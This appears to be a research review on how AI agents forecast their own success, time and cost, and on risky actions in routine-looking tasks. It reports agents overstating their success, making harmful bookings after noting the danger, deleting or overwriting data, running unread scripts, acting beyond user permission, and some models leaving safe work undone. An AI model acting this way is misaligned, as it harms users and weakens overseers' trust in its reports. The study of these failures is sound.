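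*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by predicting both kinds of difficulty from the same activations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. In the open model GPT-OSS, the correlation with success rate fell as the researchers raised the amount of reasoning, probably because the probe reads the activations before the model reasons, and reasoning changes which questions the model can solve.

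A model's activations reflect how hard people find a question better than they reflect whether the model will get it wrong. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) translated contest problems into 21 languages. They found that difficulty probes on a model's early layers carried over fairly well from one language to another, so the signal is evidently more than a response to particular words. An agent whose caution depends on this signal will treat a job that people find simple, such as renumbering pages, as simple for itself.

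A probe can detect difficulty in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information, and attempts to test whether it does by altering the activations have given confusing results. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a small mathematics model's activations towards "easy", its accuracy improved. In their example, the unaltered model repeated one word until it ran out of space. The push stopped the repetition, which has little to do with judging difficulty.

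Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found components of Qwen2.5-7B that respond differently to easy and hard problems, and adjusted them so that a probe read every problem as harder. The model then wrote up to 15% less on easy problems, which the researchers interpret as giving up early. Their controls weaken this interpretation, because altering randomly chosen components of Qwen sometimes changed the reading of a separately fitted probe more than altering the selected ones did. In Llama 3.1, the same kind of adjustment towards "hard" lengthened answers by an average of 267 tokens.

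Signals from the start of an attempt seem to carry much the same information, and several studies report that they predict whether a model will solve a problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed one such result. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.849 when comparing attempts at different problems, but 0.496, about chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem. The signal distinguished hard problems from easy ones but didn't show which attempts at a given problem would fail.

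Bulut also tested two small models on held-out problems. Predictions based only on the question had an AUROC of 0.83, and early signals raised it to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.05 to +0.17, so the test can't rule out a moderate benefit. Larger models or later signals may give different results.

### Effort on easy and hard questions

The length of a model's reasoning is another sign of how hard it judges a question to be. Most studies report that models reason too long on questions that really are easy, which is the reverse of what would happen if they thought too little about questions that look easy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models tend to reason too long on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

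*Think How to Think* (2025) compares a small reasoning model with an ordinary model of the same size. The reasoning model's answers were around 400% longer on both school arithmetic and harder mathematics, while its accuracy was 5.3% higher on the arithmetic and 22.4% higher on the harder problems. The paper takes the similar increase in length as a sign that reasoning models perceive difficulty poorly. That doesn't quite follow, because if the ordinary model already writes more on hard problems, multiplying both lengths by the same factor still gives the hard problems more reasoning.

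Reasoning longer on harder problems doesn't always help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that reasoning length made little difference to accuracy on questions a model almost always or almost never solved. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest near the usual length of a correct answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a similar pattern on puzzles whose size could be adjusted. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on the largest. These results are from mid-2025 models, and the sizes separating the three groups are surely different for newer ones.

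All of these comparisons sort questions by actual difficulty. Akimitsu's experiment comes closer to testing a task that is harder than it looks. The irrelevant passage had no clear effect on how many tokens the models wrote overall, and their responses arrived about 12% sooner. The models that reason by default used no more reasoning than they did without the passage, although it lowered their accuracy by 11 points.

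## How well agents predict their own success

Unlike a model answering a quiz question once, an agent can take dozens of steps on a task and could reassess its chances of success at any of them. Researchers have asked agents to estimate those chances before, during and after a run, and most of the estimates were far too high. But most of the tasks were hard, and hard tasks make people overconfident too.

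### Before and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average.

A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's probability of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards the finished code change, called a patch. It could never run the code or the tests.

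The table shows the mean estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
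| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Gemini succeeded least often and was the most confident. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

For all three models, the AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it, even though judging a finished patch should be easier because the agent can read the solution as well as the problem. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an agent looking at a finished patch pays more attention to how reasonable the code looks and less to how hard the task is.

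One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because success depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in another program. After the work, the estimate was 82% because the patch's logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. When the researchers told the agent to look for bugs instead, the AUROC rose for Claude and Gemini, which fits this explanation, but not for GPT.

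The difference between the two forecasts could be chance, since each model had only 22 to 35 successes. Claude's 95% confidence interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. GPT's is 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after. That all three models' scores fell doesn't add much evidence, because this would happen one time in eight if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch gave no clear benefit than that it did harm.

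All of these agents would have scored better by giving their actual success rate as the estimate for every task. If GPT had stated 35% each time, its Brier score would have been 0.23, lower and therefore better than the 0.33 it scored for estimates made before the work and the 0.40 for those made after. However, this method requires knowing the success rate, which the agents misjudged.

Asking a second model would rarely have exposed the errors. Before the work, all three models gave forecasts on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and they were right on only 13% of those tasks. Favouritism towards their own work does not fully explain the overconfidence. In a smaller comparison, ratings were too high whichever model wrote the patches and whichever rated them. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

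Barkan and colleagues also found that every model overestimated its success rate on their 1,140 short programming tasks, even though they had warned the models in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Most models still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

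### During a run

The estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment fell as the work went on and rose again once the patch was complete. The apparent growth in doubt wasn't useful for predicting failure, because it was no stronger on runs that went on to fail. Mean confidence on successful runs stayed within 5 points of mean confidence on failed runs throughout. Claude's estimates fell on 97% of the tasks, and by slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points).

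This is likely because a half-finished patch looks incomplete whether or not the final one will work. Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that figure is uncertain because Gemini had only 22 successes.

Claude's results also show how misleading average overconfidence can be. Claude's average was +10 points at the halfway mark and −10 at three quarters, so it was probably close to zero somewhere in between. The AUROC was 0.52 at both points, so the estimates were almost useless for deciding which runs to stop.

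Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt software repairs and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The researchers had told the models in the prompt that they would be scored on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success at the repairs.

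The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on those they failed. Their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved in the early steps, then fell below its starting value as confidence on the failures caught up. Anyone using these estimates to stop bad runs would have done best to check them in the early steps. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures after finishing than at the first step, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

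Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for an estimate mid-conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the record. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A monitor that treats rising confidence as a good sign, or falling confidence as a warning, would have to be tested with the same agent and the same way of asking as in actual use.

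In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, replayed the beginning of each run to the same model, and asked how much more of its budget it would need to finish. The model could also declare the task impossible. On runs that ended in failure, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little of the budget.

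Judging a single step may be harder still. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models assess their own performance as embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a physical or simulated environment. The models' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right about the current state of the task than to whether they were right about what the latest step had changed. An agent that has just run a command needs to judge what changed to know whether the command worked.

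### Deciding whether to attempt a task

An inflated forecast does harm only if it changes a decision. Suppose that success earns G, failure costs L, and declining the task earns nothing. If the chance of success is p, attempting the task earns on average

p × G − (1 − p) × L

so it pays only when p is greater than L / (G + L). If success earns 1 and failure costs 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%.

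Suppose an agent gains 1 if it succeeds at a task and loses 4 if it fails, so attempting the task is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above a threshold of 80%. An agent that believes its chance is 85% will attempt the task, expecting to gain 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 on average. If its true chance is 60%, it loses 4 × 0.40 − 0.60 = 1 on average. If the loss from failure is also 1, the threshold is 50%, and the same overconfidence doesn't change the decision. The agent is right to attempt the task, although it gains 0.20 on average instead of the 0.70 it expected. Overconfidence leads to a bad attempt only when the threshold lies between the true chance and the believed one.

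Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' decisions follow from their estimates, using the contracts that pay $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see its earlier decisions and results. The researchers chose the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with an equal chance of either kind. On average, a model would therefore earn nothing by accepting every contract, and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it would complete successfully.

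Nearly all of each model's decisions fit a single threshold of stated confidence, above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. The models were somewhat risk-averse, since their thresholds for an even bet were above 50%. Their choices were therefore sensible given their stated confidence, but they lost money they could have kept because that confidence was too high.

Experience helped some models more than others. GPT-4.1's mean forecast hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It became no better at telling which tasks it could do, but it had some ability to tell from the start, so declining the contracts it was least sure of removed more failures than successes. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. At the ninth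 contract, every model still predicted an average chance of success above 50%.

These contracts are the best evidence that overestimating success causes bad decisions, but they don't quite prove it. The model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen an estimate to suit a decision it was already going to make. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for them separately. A model first answers a question and reports its confidence, and only later decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. The link therefore exists even when the model isn't asked for both at once, though something else in the model could still cause both.

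The stakes in the contracts were also always equal. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes. Its ten models scored 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 99%. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

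On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5 mini's mean stated confidence was 67%. When the penalty was 10 or more, which puts the confidence threshold at 91% or higher, its decisions matched the rule in only 26% of cases, even when the rule was applied to its own stated confidence.

A model with a fixed threshold a little above 50% would look rational in Barkan and colleagues' test but would take too many risks in this one. The tests also differ in other ways, since Wang and colleagues' models answered questions and saw no results from earlier attempts. But if agents also ignore the size of the penalty, correcting their forecasts will not be enough when that penalty is large. An agent that correctly estimated a 60% chance of success in the example above would still take the task if it used a 50% threshold, which is right only when the possible gain and loss are equal.

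### Overconfidence by model and by task

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models for forecasts on terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems, repairs software or processes data by typing commands. The models were GLM-5.2, a large model with freely available weights; Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device; and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks.

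The models saw only the task description and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged. To measure the actual difficulty, they ran each model up to 32 times on every task. One benchmark had 100 tasks and the other had 89 harder ones. Each forecast in the table is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Mean forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
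| GLM-5.2 | Easier | 73% | 86% | +13 |
| GLM-5.2 | Harder | 62% | 77% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | Easier | 55% | 77% | +22 |
| Tmax-9B | Harder | 32% | 56% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Easier | 42% | 80% | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Harder | 22% | 63% | +41 |

Every model was more overconfident on the harder benchmark, but only by 2 or 3 points, because forecasts fell almost as much as success rates. With about 100 tasks in each benchmark, a difference that small could easily be chance. On Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sensitivity measure, where 1 is ideal, the models score between about 0.8 and 0.9, compared with 0.37 for untrained people in the 1980 quiz. The two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so the comparison is rough. Most of the overconfidence was present on both benchmarks, and little of it grew with difficulty.

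The differences between models are much larger. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its mean forecast was only 6 points higher. The forecasts seem to reflect how hard a task is in general without allowing enough for the weakness of the model making them. This fits the earlier finding that a model's activations are a better guide to how hard people find a question than to whether the model will get it wrong.

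On one task involving authentication over a network connection, both models forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its forecast, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

Comparing Tmax-9B with Qwen3.5-9B suggests that calibration can improve without much better self-knowledge. The extra training reduced overconfidence on the easier benchmark by 16 points, 13 from a higher success rate and only 3 from lower forecasts.

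Even GLM-5.2, the best calibrated of the three, had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have got by always predicting its average success rate.

Suvarna and colleagues also had the models read the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and pick the one that seemed most likely to have succeeded. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's picks had succeeded 65% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B's 54%, compared with 42% for random picks and 85% for perfect ones. So the models could recognise success to some extent. They could see the output of every command, while Kaddour and colleagues' agents could only read code, which may be why those agents did little better than chance.

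An agent can still be very poor at recognising its own success on a particular task. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of success before trying to register a machine-learning model with a tracking tool. It succeeded in one of 32 attempts, but afterwards rated 31 of them as successes.

### Are the agents overconfident, or are the tasks just hard?

The agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues failed at least two thirds of the tasks. People are overconfident on quizzes that hard, and Michael and colleagues call regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the hard–easy effect. Benchmark designers also have a reason to choose tasks that current models fail, much as quiz writers like questions where the obvious cue is misleading.

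As with the quizzes, choosing tasks this way can make an unbiased agent look overconfident. For example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its ordinary work, and so always states 90% confidence, will look overconfident by 55 percentage points on a benchmark where it succeeds 35% of the time. Hidden tests that wrongly reject good work would widen this gap.

Some evidence against selection as the whole explanation comes from Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. They warned the models in the prompt that some tasks were very challenging and told them to learn from their failures. This gave an agent good reason to stop assuming an ordinary mix of tasks, yet all the models' forecasts stayed above the true success rate of 50%. However, the models had only eight earlier contracts to learn from, and declined contracts gave them no new results, so a sensible agent might also have lowered its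 forecasts only part of the way to 50%.

GLM-5.2's 13 points of overconfidence on the easier terminal benchmark are harder to explain by difficulty, because it succeeded 73% of the time. The untrained participants in the 1980 quiz were neither over- nor underconfident at 78% accuracy. With their sensitivity of 0.37, they would be about 3 points overconfident at 73%.

Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 24 points between the two terminal benchmarks, but its overconfidence grew only slightly. This also suggests that difficulty is not the main cause, since overconfidence should otherwise have grown much more.

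Newer models still overestimate their success on long engineering tasks. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), each model read the record of its own finished run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. The models were told how the hidden cases differed from the ones used during development and were asked to name the main risk to the result, which should have encouraged caution. Every model's mean forecast was still too high, with errors ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon.

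*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that, on average, agents overestimated their scores on long, specialised tasks. The smallest model was the most overconfident, and turning reasoning on or off made almost no difference.

Not all agents are overconfident. *rTaste* (2026) tests the judgment of research agents by having them design an experiment and forecast whether a particular result will occur. It reports that GPT-6 Astra and three other models stated probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stated probabilities that were too low. These forecasts are about an experiment's result rather than the agent's own success, and agents may make different errors in the two kinds of forecast. Despite their reading and searching, the agents didn't forecast measurably better than an outside model that saw only the paper the research started from and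 what the agent had registered about its experiments.

None of these experiments used tasks that agents nearly always complete, such as changing page numbers. The nearest evidence comes from quizzes, where models were underconfident by 5 to 12 points on question sets they got about 95% right. If agents behave similarly, they will be too cautious about tasks that really are easy.

Average overconfidence would be a poor way to measure this, because it can never exceed the failure rate. An agent that fails at 1% of its routine tasks and always states 100% confidence is only 1 point overconfident, but its forecasts are the same whether it is about to fail or succeed. For tasks like these, a researcher would have to collect enough failures to see whether confidence was any lower before them. At a 1% failure rate, collecting 50 failures takes about 5,000 runs.

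### Estimates of time and cost

An agent's estimates of how long a task will take and how much computing it will use are another sign of how hard it thinks the task is. Agents underestimate computing but overestimate time, whereas general optimism would lead them to underestimate both.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict how many tokens they would use on 500 software repairs. The models could explore the code before answering. All eight predicted too few, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39 at best. Actual use is partly unpredictable, since the highest token count in four runs at the same task was typically about twice the lowest.

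The errors were largest for input tokens, the text that a model reads. The model rereads the whole conversation at every round, so total input grows faster than the number of rounds. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens over 10 rounds and 420,000 over 20. An agent that expected half as many rounds as it needed would predict only about a quarter of the input.

Lin and colleagues asked models to estimate the remaining budget as a range and found the same bias. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the true figure was above the range more often than below it. The settings included puzzles and software repairs, with budgets measured in tokens, and a simulated warehouse, with a budget of money, weeks and storage space. Within a setting, the weaker models were more optimistic about finishing, similar to the pattern on the terminal tasks.

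Forecasts of working time err in the other direction. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models' estimates were four to seven times too long, and that models predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared three newer agents' forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
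|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |

These agents overestimate how long their own tasks will take, whereas people usually underestimate, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. This may be because the text the agents learned from describes how long people take. The agents do partly account for being faster than people. In a preliminary test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that a skilled professional would need three to four times as long as the agents themselves would.

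The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual running times, so the three agents could tell long tasks from short ones. Sol's error was mostly a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three. Overestimating running time doesn't mean the agents were pessimistic about succeeding, since a task can take less time than expected and still fail.

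Garikaparthi's results suggest that agents are much worse at judging which of two tasks will take longer when the labels give a misleading impression of the tasks' complexity. GPT-5 was right on 18% of these counter-intuitive pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

People can also misjudge how difficult a task will be for an agent. Experienced programmers had sorted Bai and colleagues' tasks by how long each would take a person. On 6.7% of the tasks expected to take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average task expected to take over an hour.

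## Whether agents underestimate the risk of routine-looking actions

An agent can accurately predict whether it will succeed and still misjudge risk, because a command can run without error and delete the wrong folder. Researchers therefore need a different kind of test for whether agents underestimate the danger of actions that look routine.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a researcher builds 400 tasks that look routine and 400 that look alarming, and makes the final action harmful in 40 of each. Before taking the final action, the agent states the probability that it will do harm. A calibrated agent's estimates would average 10% in both groups. An agent that underestimates the risk of routine-looking actions might average 3% on the routine-looking tasks and 25% on the alarming ones.

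No published experiment appears to vary how routine an action looks, hold its danger fixed, and ask agents to estimate that danger before acting. Instead, researchers put a hazard into an ordinary task and count how often agents do the harm. These counts show that agents cause damage, but not why. If an agent tidying a disk deletes a folder called "old" that the payroll program still needs, the mistake could have at least five different causes.

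| Cause | What happened | Did the agent misjudge the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was not visible | No file the agent could open mentions payroll | Yes, but its estimate was reasonable |
| The agent did not look | A note in the folder mentions payroll, and the agent never opens it | Possibly |
| The agent did not combine the facts | The agent reads that payroll needs everything on drive 7, and elsewhere that "old" is on drive 7 | Possibly |
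| The agent recognised the danger and went on | The agent writes that payroll needs the folder, then deletes it | No |
| The agent misread its permission | The user asked only for a list of folders to delete | Not necessarily |

When the danger isn't visible, as with a command that has hidden effects, the agent underestimates the risk but has no way to make a better estimate. An agent that deletes a folder without opening its notes may have decided that the deletion was too safe to be worth checking, much as people stop thinking when an answer feels right. Or it may not be in the habit of opening notes, in which case it made no judgment about that folder.

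An agent that fails to combine two facts may likewise have considered the risk but left out a fact, or it may never have considered the risk. An agent that recognises the danger and goes ahead anyway has estimated the risk correctly, so a better estimate wouldn't help. An agent can also exceed its permissions while judging correctly that the action will do no damage.

### Bookings that are harmful only in combination

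Zhou and colleagues designed their booking tasks, including the hot-tub session for a pregnant client, so that an agent can spot the danger only by combining two pages, one with a fact about a person and the other with a fact about the thing to be booked. Their benchmark, SEAM, has 150 such conflicts, from allergies to expired consent. In each task the agent reads a request by email, opens a booking site, fills in a form, confirms it and replies, which takes at least 10 steps.

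Two people judged a sample of 36 conflicts. They would not have made any of the harmful bookings as asked, and would have completed nearly all of the safe ones. This suggests that a careful human assistant would notice these dangers.

The table shows how often agents made the harmful booking, how often they still made it when the user's instruction included one sentence stating the hazard, and how often they completed the safe twin.

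| Agent | Harmful booking | Harmful booking, hazard stated by user | Safe twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, reasoning | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, reasoning | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K3, reasoning | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
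| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | 0.7% | 0.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |

The general-purpose models in the test, including those in the top six rows, made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. They completed at least 91.8% of the safe twins, so they could do the work and weren't refusing at random. When the user stated the hazard, the rate of harmful bookings fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Reasoning lowered the rate in all four models that the researchers ran with and without it, but never to zero.

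The proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI made the harmful booking at most 3.6% of the time. In three of the five configurations, the rate was low partly because the models also left many safe tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning stopped on 32.5% of the matched safe tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort mostly ran out of steps, so its 0.2% rate of harmful bookings isn't evidence of good judgment. The same model at low effort did much better, completing 83.6% of the safe bookings with a harmful booking rate of 3.6%.

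Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings but left more than a fifth of the safe ones undone. With one hazardous booking in a thousand, it would be a better choice than Kimi-K3 only if one harmful booking were worse than about 500 safe ones left undone.

Failure to look at the relevant information explains few of the main results. The booking site's log shows that the general-purpose models opened the page with the fact about the person in at least 99.3% of runs where the task led them to it. In a separate set of runs, Zhou and colleagues put that fact in an email that the task gave no reason to open. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash opened the email in 6% of runs with reasoning and in none without it, and made the harmful booking in more than nine runs out of ten. It avoided the harm in eight of the nine runs where it opened the email. In the other runs it did fail to look, though a busy human assistant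 might well not have opened the email either.

To find out whether the models understood the danger, the researchers showed them the same pages outside the task and asked whether the booking should go ahead. With reasoning, the two DeepSeek models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful bookings and 9–15% of the safe ones. During the task, they had made 18–51% of the harmful bookings, and they answered "stop" for 81–89% of these when asked. If their answers had been unrelated to their actions, they would have answered "stop" for 90–97% of these too. Whether a model recognised a particular danger when asked was therefore only weakly related to whether it avoided that danger during the task.

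Some of the gap probably comes from a change in threshold. When asked about the pages, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning had a d′ (its ability to tell hazardous bookings from safe ones) of somewhere between 2.3 and 3.2. During the task it avoided 48% of the harmful bookings and failed to complete 2% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of 2.0. Its criterion rose from about 0 or slightly below to about 1, meaning that it needed a much stronger impression of danger before it stopped. With its original criterion, a d′ of 2.0 would still have been enough to avoid 83–92% of the harmful bookings. (This counts unfinished runs as stops.)

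In their written reasoning, the agents seem to recognise the danger and go ahead anyway. In 81–87% of its harmful runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking. In one run it noted that the booking was for an MRI scan and the patient had a pacemaker, called this "a potential safety issue", and booked the scan. It almost never warned the user afterwards. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash didn't mention the fact about the person that made the booking harmful in 98.8% of its harmful runs, which looks more like a failure to combine the facts. The models were also much worse at judging the pages without reasoning, answering "stop" for 62–73% of harmful bookings and 38–44% of safe ones.

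However, an agent that wrote down the danger may have lost track of it before the final click. The program running these agents kept their earlier replies and actions, but it discarded their earlier reasoning and all screenshots except the current one and the two before it. By the confirmation page, an agent could no longer see an email it had read several pages before, or its reasoning about that email.

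The experiment in which Zhou and colleagues interrupted runs at the last page fits this explanation. Agents said the booking should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was in the booking site's own record, but in only 2–14% when they had read it earlier in an email. So when they were about to act, these agents mostly judged the harmful booking to be safe. They underestimated the risk, apparently because they had lost track of a fact rather than because bookings look harmless.

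Lost facts may also explain why the location of a warning mattered so much. When a sentence about the hazard was in the email, 7–58% of the harmful bookings remained, compared with 1–17% when the same sentence was in the user's instruction, which the agent has throughout the run. When the warning was in the instruction, attributing it to the email's sender made little difference.

The same problem occurs with limits that don't concern safety. The researchers replaced some of the safety limits with spending limits, such as a rule against tours above £250. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 93% with it. On the matching safety tasks, it took the harmful action in 82% and 53% of runs, respectively. The agent gave dangers more weight than budgets, the opposite of what one would expect if it were especially blind to risk.

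### Dangers in ordinary chores

Zhou and colleagues' agents had to open the relevant pages to make a booking. In other tasks, an agent can skip the page or file that would have warned it. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests where the agent's own actions could cause harm, for example by forwarding a document that contained passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 62.4% of 141 such tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 40.4%. Newer models have since replaced both.

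These figures overstate how often a single run goes wrong, because a task counted as harmful if the agent did the harm in any of three runs. An agent with a 25% chance of doing harm in each run would score 58%. The tasks also had no matching safe versions, so the researchers couldn't measure how well the agents told dangerous requests from safe ones.

The run records show that when a task involved setting up a software project, both Claude models read the project's description and then ran its setup scripts without opening them. A polished project description seems to encourage this failure to check, since Opus did inspect suspicious scripts that arrived by email.

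In other tasks, Opus read an abusive message in full and forwarded it as asked. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model would have refused to write such a message but regarded forwarding it as neutral. If so, it had all the facts but misjudged how bad forwarding the message was.

When the two Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step. Ding and colleagues infer that the models check a request for danger when it arrives and rarely reconsider. That would be a serious weakness in routine-looking work, where the request is harmless and the danger appears later. But the newer models that Zhou and colleagues tested never stopped when they read the email, and stopped at the booking form about half the time.

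*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent only on tasks it could already do. The researchers kept each instruction but changed the computer's contents so that an easy shortcut would do damage. For example, one instruction was to clear the YouTube entries from a browsing history. They added entries from other sites, which an agent taking the shortcut would delete too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished all 45 tasks but did damage in 17 of them (37.8%), most often by overwriting or deleting something.

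A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked each action before it took effect. The number of tasks with damage fell only from 17 to 15, and the number completed safely stayed the same. Gemini had been the best of several models at classifying single actions, getting 80% right overall, but it did much worse on actions from these modified tasks. Gemini did not have to finish the tasks itself, so its misses suggest that the dangers were hard to recognise from a single screen.

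Vague wording can lead to the same kind of damage. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from tasks that two agents had each completed five times without harm. A program then searched for small, innocent rewordings that would make an agent do harm, with up to ten attempts per task. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, it found one for 72.5% of the operating-system tasks.

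An agent asked to set up one restricted account turned on password logins for the whole system. Agents also deleted too much when given vague requests to clean up. When the researchers tried 117 confirmed rewordings on seven other agents, 35–54% of the rewordings caused harm in at least one of three runs.

The experiment shows that small changes in a harmless-looking request can make a large difference. It can't show how often ordinary wordings lead to harm, because it was a search for harmful ones. Five harmless runs also don't prove that the original wording was safe, since an agent with a 10% chance of doing harm in each run has a 59% chance of completing five without any. The agents seem to have misunderstood how much the user wanted changed, which is closer to misreading what they were permitted to do than to misjudging a probability.

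### Doing more than the user allowed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents take actions the user hasn't permitted. For instance, a user might ask which emails could be archived, and the agent might archive them. The researchers turned 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into a benchmark of 286 tasks, AuthorizationBench. They counted any action beyond the user's permission as overstepping, even if it did no damage, and every task could be completed without overstepping.

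Four models, each run in three agent programs at low and high reasoning effort, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, program and effort. Overall, it was about the same with low effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). The test detects only the oversteps defined for each task, so the agents may have committed others.

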